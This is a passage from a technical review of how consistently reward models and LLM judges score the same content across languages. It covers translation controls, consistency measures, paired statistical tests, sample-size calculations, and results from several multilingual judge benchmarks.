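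Kumar similarly used the LLM's verdicts to compare the full set of translations with those that fully kept the contrast. Stereotype scores fell further below the English originals for translations than for reworded English, by 0.020 across all translations and 0.018 across those that fully kept the contrast. Translation errors therefore explain little of the overall shift, although in some languages, such as French, the shift shrank considerably when only the latter were counted. Kumar acknowledges that an LLM is a weaker check than a native speaker. It is weaker still in a test of LLM judges, because the checker and the judge may overlook the same mistakes.

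### Text first written in the other language

Translation artefacts disappear if Hindi speakers write the Hindi text themselves. MM-Eval uses human-written conversations in seven languages for its chat items. But such conversations cover different things in each language, so a higher average score in one language may only mean that the responses in that language are better.

Generating responses separately in each language can produce misleading comparisons, as MM-Eval's mathematics items show. Son and colleagues had a language model write solutions in each language, then asked evaluators to pick the correct one. Evaluators did better in low-resource languages, although they did worse in those languages on other tasks. Son and colleagues suggest that the model's wrong solutions were less convincing in low-resource languages and therefore easier to spot. If so, the difference came from the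 test material, not the evaluators.

The remedy is to also translate Hindi originals into English, so that the English version is the translation. Suppose an evaluator scores Hindi 1.5 points higher than English when the originals are English, but only 0.3 points higher when the originals are Hindi. If being a translation adds the same amount to the score in both languages, averaging the two differences cancels that amount. The Hindi offset is then 0.9 points, rather than the 1.5 found with English originals alone, and being a translation adds 0.6.

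### Round trips

Hindi originals with good responses are not always available. A round trip is a cheaper control: translate the English text into Hindi and back into English, so that the English version has also been through the translation system. Continuing for one more step gives four versions. Here are invented average scores for them:

| Version | Number of translations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
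| English original | 0 | 2.0 |
| Hindi | 1 | 3.5 |
| English again | 2 | 2.6 |
| Hindi again | 3 | 3.6 |

Comparing the first two rows directly suggests a Hindi offset of 1.5 points. But English also gained 0.6 points from round-trip translation, without any change of language. Comparing the first Hindi version with the round-trip English, so that both are machine translations, reduces the estimate to 0.9 points.

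That estimate may be too low, because the round-trip English has been through the system twice and the Hindi only once. The fourth version helps here. Let h be the Hindi offset and T(k) the number of points that k translations add. The table gives

h + T(1) = 1.5, T(2) = 0.6 and T(3) − T(1) = 0.1.

If further translations never lower the score, T(2) lies between T(1) and T(3). T(1) must then be between 0.5 and 0.6, and h between 0.9 and 1.0. Without the fourth version, the tester would know only that T(1) is between 0 and 0.6, so h could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.5.

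The calculation assumes that translation adds the same amount to a Hindi text's score as to an English one's. Zhang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, since the judge's bias toward machine-translated text varied with the language. A tester who has some Hindi originals can check the assumption by translating them into English and back, then scoring the originals and the back-translated versions. Meaning can also change during a round trip, so the back-translated English needs the same quality checks as the Hindi.

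### A round-trip control in practice

Kumar used round-trip translation to measure how much scores change when the language stays the same, translating 362 English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. The scores measured stereotyping in language models, not the quality of responses, but the procedure would work equally well for reward models. The average score on the originals was 0.536, where 0.5 means no preference for the stereotyped sentence. Round-trip translation changed a typical model's average by about 0.008.

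By that standard, the drop of 0.007 in Spanish is unremarkable, while the drop of 0.030 in Hindi is large. A direct comparison on the same items confirms this. Hindi scores fell 0.029 further than those for the reworded English (95% interval 0.015 to 0.043), and Spanish scores fell 0.006 further (95% interval −0.009 to 0.021). Without the control, both languages would have appeared to differ from English in all ten models.

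The amount of ordinary variation measured by round-trip translation depends on the intermediate language. Round trips through German left 28% of the text fields unchanged and moved the average by only 0.002, while round trips through Japanese left fewer than 10% unchanged and moved it by 0.010. A language closely related to English can therefore make ordinary variation look smaller than it is. Using several intermediate languages, including at least one distant from English, is safer.

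Scores for individual items changed far more than the averages. The standard deviation of the change was 0.20 for reworded English and 0.21 for translations, so much of what looks like an item-by-language interaction could come from wording. Kumar also had a language model reword some of the Hindi and Spanish items within the same language. Scores before and after rewording were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. However, these rewordings were light and left 41% of the text fields unchanged.

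A control should also show that the test can detect a real shift. Kumar added shifts of known size to the reworded English scores and reran the analysis. With about 360 items, the analysis detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, one of 0.04 in 70%, and one of 0.02 in 19%. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so with 50 items, as in the parallel part of MM-Eval, a shift would have to be about 2.7 times as large to be detected as often, if the scores varied as much from item to item.

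## Choosing a measure of consistency

Researchers have used at least nine measures of cross-lingual consistency, and the same evaluator can look perfect on one and poor on another. An invented benchmark of 100 response pairs shows why. For simplicity, every pair gets the same scores within each language. In English, the chosen response scores 4 and the rejected one −4. Language B has an offset of 3, so its scores are 7 and −1. Language C has a slope of 0.5, so its scores are 2 and −2.

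| Measure | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa against English | – | 1 | 1 |
| Average score minus English, all responses | – | +3 | 0 |
| Average score minus English, chosen only | – | +3 | −2 |
| Average score minus English, rejected only | – | +3 | +2 |
| Acceptance rate at a threshold of −1.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Gap divided by the largest gap | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
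| CARB consistency, with k = 0.2 | – | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Slope against English | – | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error against English | – | 9 | 4 |

### Measures of verdicts

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. It is 100% in all three languages because neither the offset nor the compression reverses a verdict. Accuracy can also hide reversals that do occur. If 10 of 100 verdicts are right in English but wrong in Hindi, and 10 others are wrong in English but right in Hindi, both languages have the same accuracy although a fifth of the verdicts differ. With everything expressed as a share of items,

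accuracy(L) − accuracy(English) = corrections − new errors,

disagreement with English = corrections + new errors.

Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, also separated false acceptances from false rejections. Their judges decided whether a single answer was correct, so a change of language could lead them to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. On one question, three judges gave the right verdicts in English, but in Welsh one of them accepted a wrong answer and another rejected the correct one. Each error counts as one disagreement between languages, although only the first would let a wrong answer through a filter.

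Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the verdicts in the two languages agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if they were unrelated. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Gureja and colleagues calculated kappa between English and each other language, averaged the results, and found that the most accurate evaluators were not always the most consistent.

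The value of kappa depends on how the tester codes the verdicts. For example, an evaluator might be 90% accurate in both English and Hindi and give the same verdict in both languages on 94% of pairs. If the verdicts are coded as "chosen wins" and "rejected wins", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa is 0.67. If they are coded as "first response wins" and "second response wins", with the response order randomised, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.88. Kappas from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies coded verdicts the same way.

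Fleiss' kappa covers many languages at once. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, treated each language as a separate rater. For each item, the calculation starts with the share of language pairs that agree. If 8 of 10 languages accept an answer and 2 reject it, that share is 29 out of 45. Averaging over items gives P, and

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_e is the sum of the squared overall shares of each verdict. In the example, Fleiss' kappa over the three languages is 1.

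Kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same. Fu and Liu showed their judges only correct answers. On one question-answering dataset, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of them but had a kappa of only 0.14. These figures imply that any two languages gave the same verdict on about 96.1% of items, compared with 95.4% expected by chance. The low kappa means the few rejections mostly fell on different items in different languages. Liu and colleagues paired every question with one right and one wrong answer, which keeps chance agreement near 50% for a reasonably accurate judge and makes kappa easier to interpret.

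Fleiss' kappa does not show which language is the outlier. It also ignores the order of grades, so a 4 in one language and a 5 in another count as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a study of multilingual judges, also reports accuracy, because a consistent judge can still be wrong.

### Measures of raw scores

The simplest measure of a raw-score shift is the average difference over the same items:

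D(L) = average over i of [score(i, L) − score(i, English)].

In the example, D recovers B's offset exactly but is 0 for C, because rejected responses gain 2 points and chosen responses lose 2. Scores for rejected responses rise in both languages, so on their own they would suggest that the model scores both languages generously. Only the scores for chosen responses differ in direction between the two languages, rising by 3 in B and falling by 2 in C.

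Zhou and colleagues used only rejected responses in their raw-score analyses because these responses have a wider spread of scores and fewer of them are at the top of the scale, where a score in another language could not be higher. This is a good reason for judges with a maximum grade of 5, but a weaker one for reward models, whose scores have no fixed maximum. With only rejected responses, the averages cannot show whether a model is more lenient overall in a language or compresses scores towards the middle. The distinction matters in practice because Son and colleagues found such compression, for both good and bad responses, in lower-resource languages.

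An acceptance rate shows what a shift does to a filter. For one threshold applied to every language,

acceptance-rate gap = highest acceptance rate − lowest acceptance rate.

The gap in acceptance rates between languages at one threshold is a poor guide to the gap at another. At a threshold of −1.5, the chosen responses pass in every language but the rejected ones pass only in B, so the gap is 50 percentage points. At 0, the chosen responses pass and the rejected ones fail in every language, so the gap disappears. At 3, the chosen responses still pass in English and B but nothing passes in C, so the gap is 50 points again.

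Zhou and colleagues set the threshold at the median score, where a shift moves many responses across it. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, a 2-point shift raises acceptance at the median from 50% to about 66%. With a threshold that accepts the top 5%, the same shift raises acceptance to about 11%. This gap is smaller in percentage points, but the filter accepts about twice as many responses in one language as in the other.

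The gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates also exaggerates differences when there are many languages. Zhou and colleagues had 100 items per language in each category, and scores for the same item were strongly correlated across languages. Under those conditions, again assuming normal distributions, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points among 23 languages with equal true acceptance rates. The largest gap they found, 43 points, is far above that level, but small gaps are hard to interpret. A tester can estimate the chance level for any dataset by shuffling the language labels within each item many times and recalculating the gap each time.

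### Measures of gaps and item differences

MM-Eval's Language Consistency Index starts with the gap in each language, which is the average score of the chosen responses minus that of the rejected ones. For N languages,

index = (1/N) × sum over L of [gap(L) / largest gap in any language].

The gaps in the example are 8, 8 and 4, so the index is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. The index reflects C's compression but not B's offset, which cancels in the subtraction. It also depends on which languages the test includes. Adding ten languages with a gap of 8 would raise the index to 0.96 without any improvement in C.

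Sampling error lowers the index because the largest of many estimated gaps is usually an overestimate. Suppose the true gap is 8 in all 122 languages of MM-Eval's parallel part, and the estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.5. The largest estimate would then be about 9.3, and a perfectly consistent evaluator would get an index of about 0.86.

For CARB, Zhang and colleagues turned each score difference into a number between 0 and 1:

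consistency = exp(−k × |score(i, L) − score(i, prompt's language)|).

The constant k sets how fast consistency falls as the difference grows. Positive and negative differences cannot cancel, so the measure responds to offsets, compression, interactions and noise. But the values of 0.55 for B and 0.67 for C do not show which of these problems each language has, or whether its scores went up or down. The values also depend on k, and would be 0.05 and 0.14 with k = 1. A reward model with a wider range of scores will look less consistent for the same k unless the tester rescales the scores first.

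The exponential also gives little extra weight to large differences. A shift of 3 points on every item gives a consistency of 0.55. If half the items shift by 6 points and the rest don't shift, the average consistency is higher, at 0.65, although the 6-point shifts may do more harm.

The last two measures come from a scorer of web documents rather than of responses. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MuRating*, trained it to select multilingual text for training language models. They checked its consistency by comparing scores for 10,000 parallel documents, fitting a line and calculating the mean squared error. A perfectly consistent scorer would have a slope of 1 and an error of 0. The error combines two parts:

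mean squared error = (average difference)² + variance of the differences.

This is 9 + 0 for B and 0 + 4 for C. From the total alone, a reader could not tell that B has a uniform shift while C has shifts that depend on the response.

Compression lowers the slope of the fitted line, but so does random variation in the English scores, which spreads the points sideways. If quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the English scores, the expected slope is 0.8 even without compression. The ratio of average gaps (4/8 for C) largely avoids this problem because the variation averages out over many pairs.

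The line's intercept is less useful, since reward scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 points to every score in every language would leave consistency unchanged, but it would raise C's intercept from 0 to 5, because C's scores would become 12 and 8, compared with 14 and 6 in English. The shifts of −2 for chosen responses and +2 for rejected ones would stay the same, so they describe C better.

A straight-line fit can also hide uneven scatter across the scale. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade English texts and their Arabic and Spanish translations from 1 to 10. The grades matched fairly well at both ends of the scale but varied considerably in the middle.

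### Compare each item with its own translation

With parallel content, every Hindi score has an English counterpart, so the natural analysis uses the difference between the two scores for each item. Zhou and colleagues instead used a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which treats the languages as separate samples and compares the variation between language averages with the variation among responses in the same language. Most of the variation within a language comes from differences in response quality.

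Their data show how much precision this costs. Scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 5 points, but only the 18.8% of the variance that is item-by-language interaction affects a comparison within items. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference between two languages is

separate samples: √(2 × 25 / 100) = 0.71 points,

paired items: √(2 × 25 × 0.188 / 100) = 0.31 points.

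The ANOVA was still significant for every evaluator because the shifts were large. It could easily miss a smaller shift, and it does not show which languages differ.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences for comparing two models on the same questions. The same method works for comparing one evaluator's scores in two languages, and ignoring the pairing makes that comparison look too uncertain. Miller also warns that an overall average pooled across translations looks too certain if the translations are treated as independent. A multilingual mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages has 2,500 items but only 250 independent questions. In Miller's data, allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

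For several languages and both kinds of response, a mixed model does the whole analysis at once:

score = item effect + shift(L) + gap change(L) × c + error,

where c is +½ for a chosen response and −½ for a rejected one. The item effect absorbs whatever a response's score has in common across languages. In the example, B has a shift of 3 and a gap change of 0, while C has a shift of 0 and a gap change of −4. The model should also let the chosen and rejected responses of a pair have related errors, since they share a prompt.

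For verdicts, the paired equivalent is McNemar's test, which uses only the items whose verdict changes. If Hindi has 15 new errors and 5 corrections, the test calculates the probability that 20 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly, which is about 4%.

A non-significant difference does not prove consistency, because the test may have been too small to detect a shift. To support a claim that two languages get the same scores, the tester should decide in advance how large a shift would be harmless, such as 0.5 points. A 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.4 would then support the claim, while one from −0.3 to 0.9 would be inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests of this kind for changes in a model's behaviour, and resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. A tester with several translations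 of each item should likewise keep them together when resampling.

Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero removes the random variation in an LLM judge's grades. Zhou and colleagues did this, but Miller advises against it because it can turn one kind of error into another. Suppose a judge gives an English response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 otherwise, and the probabilities are reversed for the Hindi version. The average grades are 3.6 and 3.4, but at zero temperature they become 4 and 3, so a difference of 0.2 looks like a full point. Averaging repeated grades, or calculating the expected grade from the judge's output probabilities, avoids this distortion.

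### Many languages and many models

A tester who compares 22 languages with English at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false positive even if no language differs. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 68%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, offers two standard corrections for multiple comparisons.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/22, the next with 0.05/21, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It detects more real shifts and suits a first screening, while Holm's is safer for a claim about one particular language. Either correction must cover every comparison the tester made, including unpublished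 ones.

Comparing reward models requires a common scale, because a shift of 3 points may be large for one model and trivial for another. Zhou and colleagues pooled all languages within each category, then subtracted each model's average score and divided by its standard deviation. Pooling the languages preserves the differences between them. In the example, the pooled average is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.74, so B still lies 0.80 units above English.

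Standardising each language separately would remove the differences between languages, because all three languages in the example would then score +1 and −1. Pooling the languages first makes the same shift look bigger on a benchmark of very similar responses, because their scores have a small standard deviation. Dividing the shift by the average English gap between chosen and rejected responses gives a unit that is easier to interpret. In the example, B's offset is 3/8 of the usual gap between a good response and a bad one. The raw shifts should appear alongside, so that readers can apply them to a threshold.

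### How many items a test needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference between two models. For one reward model and two languages, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / δ².

Here δ is the shift to detect and s is the standard deviation of the differences within items. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. The variation in Zhou and colleagues' data gives s² = 2 × 25 × 0.188 = 9.4. The required numbers of items per language are roughly:

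| Shift to detect | Separate samples | Paired items | Paired, strictest Holm level for 22 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 100 | 20 | 35 |
| 1 point | 390 | 75 | 140 |
| 0.5 points | 1,600 | 300 | 570 |
| 0.25 points | 6,300 | 1,200 | 2,300 |

If scores vary as much as in these data, the 50 items per language in MM-Eval's parallel part are enough to reliably detect a shift of about 1.2 points, and the 2,869 in M-RewardBench are enough to detect a shift of about 0.16 points. The number of items needed also depends on the reward model. The item-by-language share of the variance ranged from 10.8% to 25.3% across the four models, so the least consistent model needs more than twice as many items as the most consistent.

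A change in the gap is harder to detect than an equal change in the scores of rejected responses alone, because both responses contribute variation. If their variation is independent, detecting it takes twice as many pairs. A large reduction in the gap is still easy to detect. For example, halving an 8-point gap is a 4-point change, which can be detected with about ten pairs.

Detecting differences in accuracy requires much larger samples. If 10% of verdicts change between two languages, detecting a 3-percentage-point drop in accuracy takes about 860 pairs. For an LLM judge, the formula has an extra term for random variation, which shrinks as the tester collects more grades per item. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

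### A minimum set

Four sets of figures are enough to separate the main kinds of inconsistency:

- **Accuracy, new errors and corrections relative to English.** Reversals matter most for best-of-N sampling. Accuracy alone would let errors and corrections cancel.
- **Average paired differences, separately for chosen and rejected responses, with confidence intervals.** Equal shifts indicate an offset, while shifts in opposite directions indicate a change in the gap. Either group alone is ambiguous.
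- **The standard deviation of the paired differences, next to the same figure for a round-trip or second translation.** An average can be zero while individual responses gain or lose several points, some of it from wording alone.
- **Acceptance rates in each language at the threshold the system will use, again separately for chosen and rejected responses.** In language B, acceptance rises from 50% to 100%, and every additional response is a bad one. A developer who uses no threshold can leave this out.

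## Do evaluators reach the same verdict in every language

Researchers have tested whether verdicts agree across languages more than any other form of consistency. In 2024, trained reward models lost much more accuracy outside English than LLM judges did. Newer evaluators have closed most of that gap, but an evaluator can be equally accurate in two languages and still reach different verdicts on the same content. Some judges still change more than 10% of their verdicts when the language changes. Almost all the evidence on trained reward models comes from M-RewardBench, while the other studies tested judges.

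### Reward models and judges on M-RewardBench

In October 2024, Gureja and colleagues tested 25 evaluators with 3 to 104 billion parameters on M-RewardBench. The evaluators were trained reward models, LLM judges, and language models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO-trained model can still score a response by how much training raised or lowered that response's probability.

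Every evaluator did worse on the translations than on the English original. The judges lost 3 points of accuracy on average and 6 at most. The reward models and the DPO-trained models each lost more than 8 points on average and more than 13 at worst. Accuracy in English correlated strongly (0.92) with accuracy in the other languages, so an English leaderboard was a good guide to which evaluators would do well in those languages, but not to how much accuracy each would lose.

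The averages also hide large differences between languages:

| Evaluator | Type | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| Gemma 2 9B | LLM judge | 76.6% | 74.3% (Korean) | 77.8% (Dutch, Portuguese) |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5% | 60.5% (Greek) | 75.5% (Portuguese) |
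| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO-trained | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

Gemma and URM have almost the same average, but URM ranks 36% of the Hebrew pairs wrongly, compared with 25% for Gemma.

Most of the trained scorers' losses came on chat items. URM lost 21 points on them, Tülu 20 and BTRM 10, while none of the judges in the top ten lost more than 3. On reasoning items, which cover mathematics and code, the top ten lost only about 2 points on average. These items have a checkable answer, and numbers and code change little in translation.

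Gureja and colleagues also compared each evaluator's verdicts in other languages with its English verdicts, and none was fully consistent. Most of the disagreements were again in chat. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B (76.6% against 71.8%), but Llama's verdicts agreed more closely with its English ones. A less accurate judge can be more consistent if it makes the same mistakes in both languages, such as preferring the same wrong response in English and in Hindi. Gemma would be the better of the two for choosing the best Hindi response, but Llama may be better for comparing how well a policy does in Hindi and in English, because an error that occurs in both languages distorts the comparison less.

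### Newer evaluators on the same benchmark

Trained reward models have improved since then. *CroCo* reports that Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picks the better response in 88.2% of M-RewardBench pairs, averaged over the 23 languages. That is 12 points above the best reward model of 2024 and nearly 5 above GPT-4 Turbo. Its preference data were entirely in English, so good verdicts in other languages do not require preference data in those languages, although the underlying language model, Qwen3-8B, is multilingual.

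Results still differ somewhat between languages. Skywork averages 90.7% on German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, which implies about 87.3% on the other languages. The judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averages 90.8% overall, and its averages for the same two groups differ by only 0.6 points.

In their study of translationese, Zhang and colleagues list accuracy on the English RewardBench next to the M-RewardBench average:

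| Evaluator | English | 23-language average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 88.1% | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 86.1% | −2.7 |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | 89.7% | 88.8% | −0.9 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 90.1% | 88.6% | −1.5 |
| Think-as-Locals 7B | 88.8% | 84.5% | −4.3 |
| M-Prometheus 7B | 76.7% | 78.0% | +1.3 |
| DIBJudge-Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 91.4% | +0.4 |

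The first three models in the table are general language models acting as judges. Most of the others are language models trained further to judge, and they write out a verdict instead of returning a raw score. The table therefore shows that judges lose little accuracy outside English, but it provides little evidence about scalar reward models like Skywork.

Differences of a point or less in this table mean little because the English benchmark still contains the items that Gureja and colleagues dropped from the translated versions. Comparing figures from separate studies is even riskier. Gureja and colleagues measured 81.1% for GPT-4o on M-RewardBench, while Zhang and colleagues measured 85.8%, a difference larger than any gap between English and the other languages in the table.

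Neither *CroCo* nor Zhang and colleagues report how often verdicts in other languages agree with the English ones, but the reported accuracies limit how often they can differ. When only two verdicts are possible on a pair, an evaluator's verdict can change between languages only if it is wrong in one of them. The share of changed verdicts therefore lies between the difference of the two error rates and their sum. For Nemotron, with average error rates of 10.3% in English and 11.2% in the other languages, that share is between 0.9% and 21.5%, so it could be either very consistent or rather inconsistent.

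### Verdicts on a single answer

A judge can also decide whether a single answer is correct, without comparing it to another. In 2025, Fu and Liu tested five judges this way, using parallel reference answers in 25 languages for question answering, mathematics, translation, summarisation and dialogue. They put the average Fleiss' kappa across languages at about 0.3, but their published values average 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge, averaging 0.34 on verdicts.

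Since all of these answers were correct, the kappas are easier to read next to the share of answers that a judge accepted. Together, the two figures imply how often two languages received the same verdict:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
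| GPT-4o, summarisation | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

The row with the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, shows less raw agreement than the first row, where kappa is only 0.14. Both measures are poor in the last row, where Llama rejected more than a third of the correct solutions. Which ones it rejected depended so much on the language that its verdicts in two languages matched only slightly more often than the 54% expected by chance.

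Fu and Liu found no direct gain from larger models or from multilingual training. Aya-Expanse-32B, which its developers trained for many languages, averaged 0.27 on verdicts, the same as Qwen-2.5-72B. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.16. Multilingual training therefore does not guarantee consistency, but it may still have an effect, since these models differ in many other ways. Verdicts matched the English ones better in European languages such as German and Spanish than in lower-resource languages such as Telugu.

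In November 2026, Liu and colleagues tested three newer evaluators on both right and wrong answers to 311 exam questions in 23 languages. The questions came from Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual multiple-choice test. Two of the evaluators were the LLM judges Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, and the third was Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI. Jev reads instructions as an LLM judge does but returns a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text.

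| Evaluator | Accuracy | Agreement with own English verdicts | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 89.6% | 93.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 85.7% | 0.63 |
| GPT-6.1 | 96.1% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

Here accuracy and consistency rank the evaluators the same way, unlike on M-RewardBench. This is partly because each exam question has one right answer, so a judge that knows it in every language will also be consistent. GPT-6.1's 97.8% consistency therefore doesn't show that it would be equally consistent about which of two chat replies is more helpful. Qwen might also have scored higher with reasoning, which Liu and colleagues turned off for Qwen but allowed briefly for GPT-6.1.

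Jev's consistency varied widely even among low-resource languages. It gave the same verdict as in English on 96.8% of answers in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba. Switching from English to a low-resource language changed 10.5% of its verdicts from right to wrong and only 1.4% from wrong to right.

The evaluators also made different kinds of error. In most of its new errors, Jev accepted a wrong answer. These false acceptances made up 8.25% of all its verdicts in low-resource languages, compared with 1.88% in high-resource ones. GPT-6.1's rate in low-resource languages was 1.03%. At every resource level, most of Qwen's new errors were correct answers that it rejected.

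### How much of the change is due to language?

A judge may change its verdict after any rewording, so some of the disagreement between languages could be general instability. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) provides figures for roughly separating this instability from the effect of language. The study introduces a language-switching protocol, Judge-LS, and applies it to LLMBar, a set of 419 English response pairs in which one response objectively follows the instruction better. In 319 of the pairs, the worse response is designed to mislead a judge.

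A language model, GPT-4.1 Mini, translated each instruction and both responses into Chinese and also into a natural mixture of Chinese and English. Yin told it to preserve every error, because a translation that repaired the worse response would make the original label wrong. Four judges then compared the responses in each version, in both orders. The results for Chinese were:

| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | New errors | Corrections | Verdicts changed by swapping order, English |
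|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 9.3% | 4.8% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 6.8% | 3.8% | 9.3% |

Ties count as wrong in these accuracies. The new errors and corrections can be calculated from the two accuracies and the share of verdicts that switched between right and wrong.

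Switching from English to Chinese changed between 11.1% and 14.4% of verdicts, or 12.7% on average, including changes to or from a tie. Swapping the order of the two responses in English changed almost as many, 12.1%. These judges are therefore unstable even within English, so the changed verdicts should not all be attributed to Chinese.

For every judge, new errors were roughly two to three times as common as corrections. Instability alone should produce about equal numbers of each, so the difference, 3 to 6 points depending on the judge, is a real loss of accuracy in the Chinese version. Yin's significance tests support this for all four judges, but they treat the two orders of an item as independent. Accounting for the dependence between them could make the result for DeepSeek borderline.

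The loss could still come from the translation rather than the language. Yin used a mechanical check for missing text and changed numbers, which flagged 19 items. Excluding them lowered the shares of changed verdicts only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8% across the Chinese and mixed versions. But no bilingual reader checked the translations, and the study had no reworded English version as a control.

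The mixed version uses Chinese sentences with English product names and terms, as many people do when writing about technical subjects. It changed 10.7% to 12.9% of verdicts, about as many as full translation. It also made the judges more sensitive to the order of the responses. Swapping the order changed 18.1% of verdicts on average in the mixed version, and for Gemini the share rose from 10.3% in English to 22.2%. If a test presents each pair in only one order, researchers could mistake this effect for a language preference.

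Even on the 100 pairs that were not designed to mislead, where the judges averaged 92.7% accuracy in English, 12.9% of their verdicts changed in Chinese.

Another test of consistency is whether a judge ranks several language models in the same order in each language. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had GPT-5 mini grade customer-support dialogues by six models in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They report that the rankings by grammar and readability were stable across languages, while the rankings by coherence were almost unrelated. Their average coherence scores do not support the second finding, since at most two of the 15 pairs of models change places between any two of the languages. The models also wrote separate dialogues in each language, so even a real change in ranking could be due to their writing and not the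 judge.

### Judges of images and charts

Some judge models evaluate answers about pictures. In *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of these models in 25 languages. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, contains more than 60,000 response pairs.

One example shows a dog tied to a bench. Both answers describe the scene, but one adds an inscription that the bench does not have. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the accurate answer in English. In French, it chose the other and praised it for correctly identifying the inscription.

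On general questions about images, GPT-5 was the most accurate model and the most consistent across languages. It averaged 81.3%, with 81.7% in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the only language in the set that Laskar and colleagues consider low-resource. Most of the models scored lowest in Kazakh. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged 68.8% but scored only 62.0% in Kazakh.

Laskar and colleagues conclude that a model's size and architecture are poor predictors of how consistently it performs across languages. They measure consistency by the variance in accuracy between languages, which is hard to interpret for weak judges. Qwen3-VL-2B has a lower variance than the 32B version, but its average accuracy is only 54.3%. A judge that is close to guessing in every language will have similar accuracy in all of them, but its verdicts on individual items may still differ completely between languages.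 The study does not report item-by-item agreement.

The same problem affects LLaVA-Critic-7B, the only model in the study trained specifically for reward modelling. It averaged 49.5%, about the same as guessing, and ranged from 44.1% in Spanish to 52.5% in Kazakh. This model writes its verdict in words, so the result is weak evidence about reward models that return a raw score.

The other half of the benchmark consists of questions about charts and has no human labels. Laskar and colleagues treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct after at least two of three human reviewers agreed with them on 93.5% of a sample. Of the 15 open models, 13 matched GPT-5 most closely in English, and 10 matched it least closely in Kazakh.

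To check whether translation caused such gaps, the researchers repeated part of the test with two weaker translators. Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8% with the best translator to 64.4% and 58.1% with the weaker ones, while the ranking of the models stayed the same. The researchers take the stable ranking as evidence that the differences between languages are genuine, but it only shows that the comparison between models is robust. Translation quality alone moved accuracy by more than 10 points, and Kazakh was only about 7 points from the average, so weaker translation into Kazakh could explain part of that gap.

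### When the two responses are in different languages

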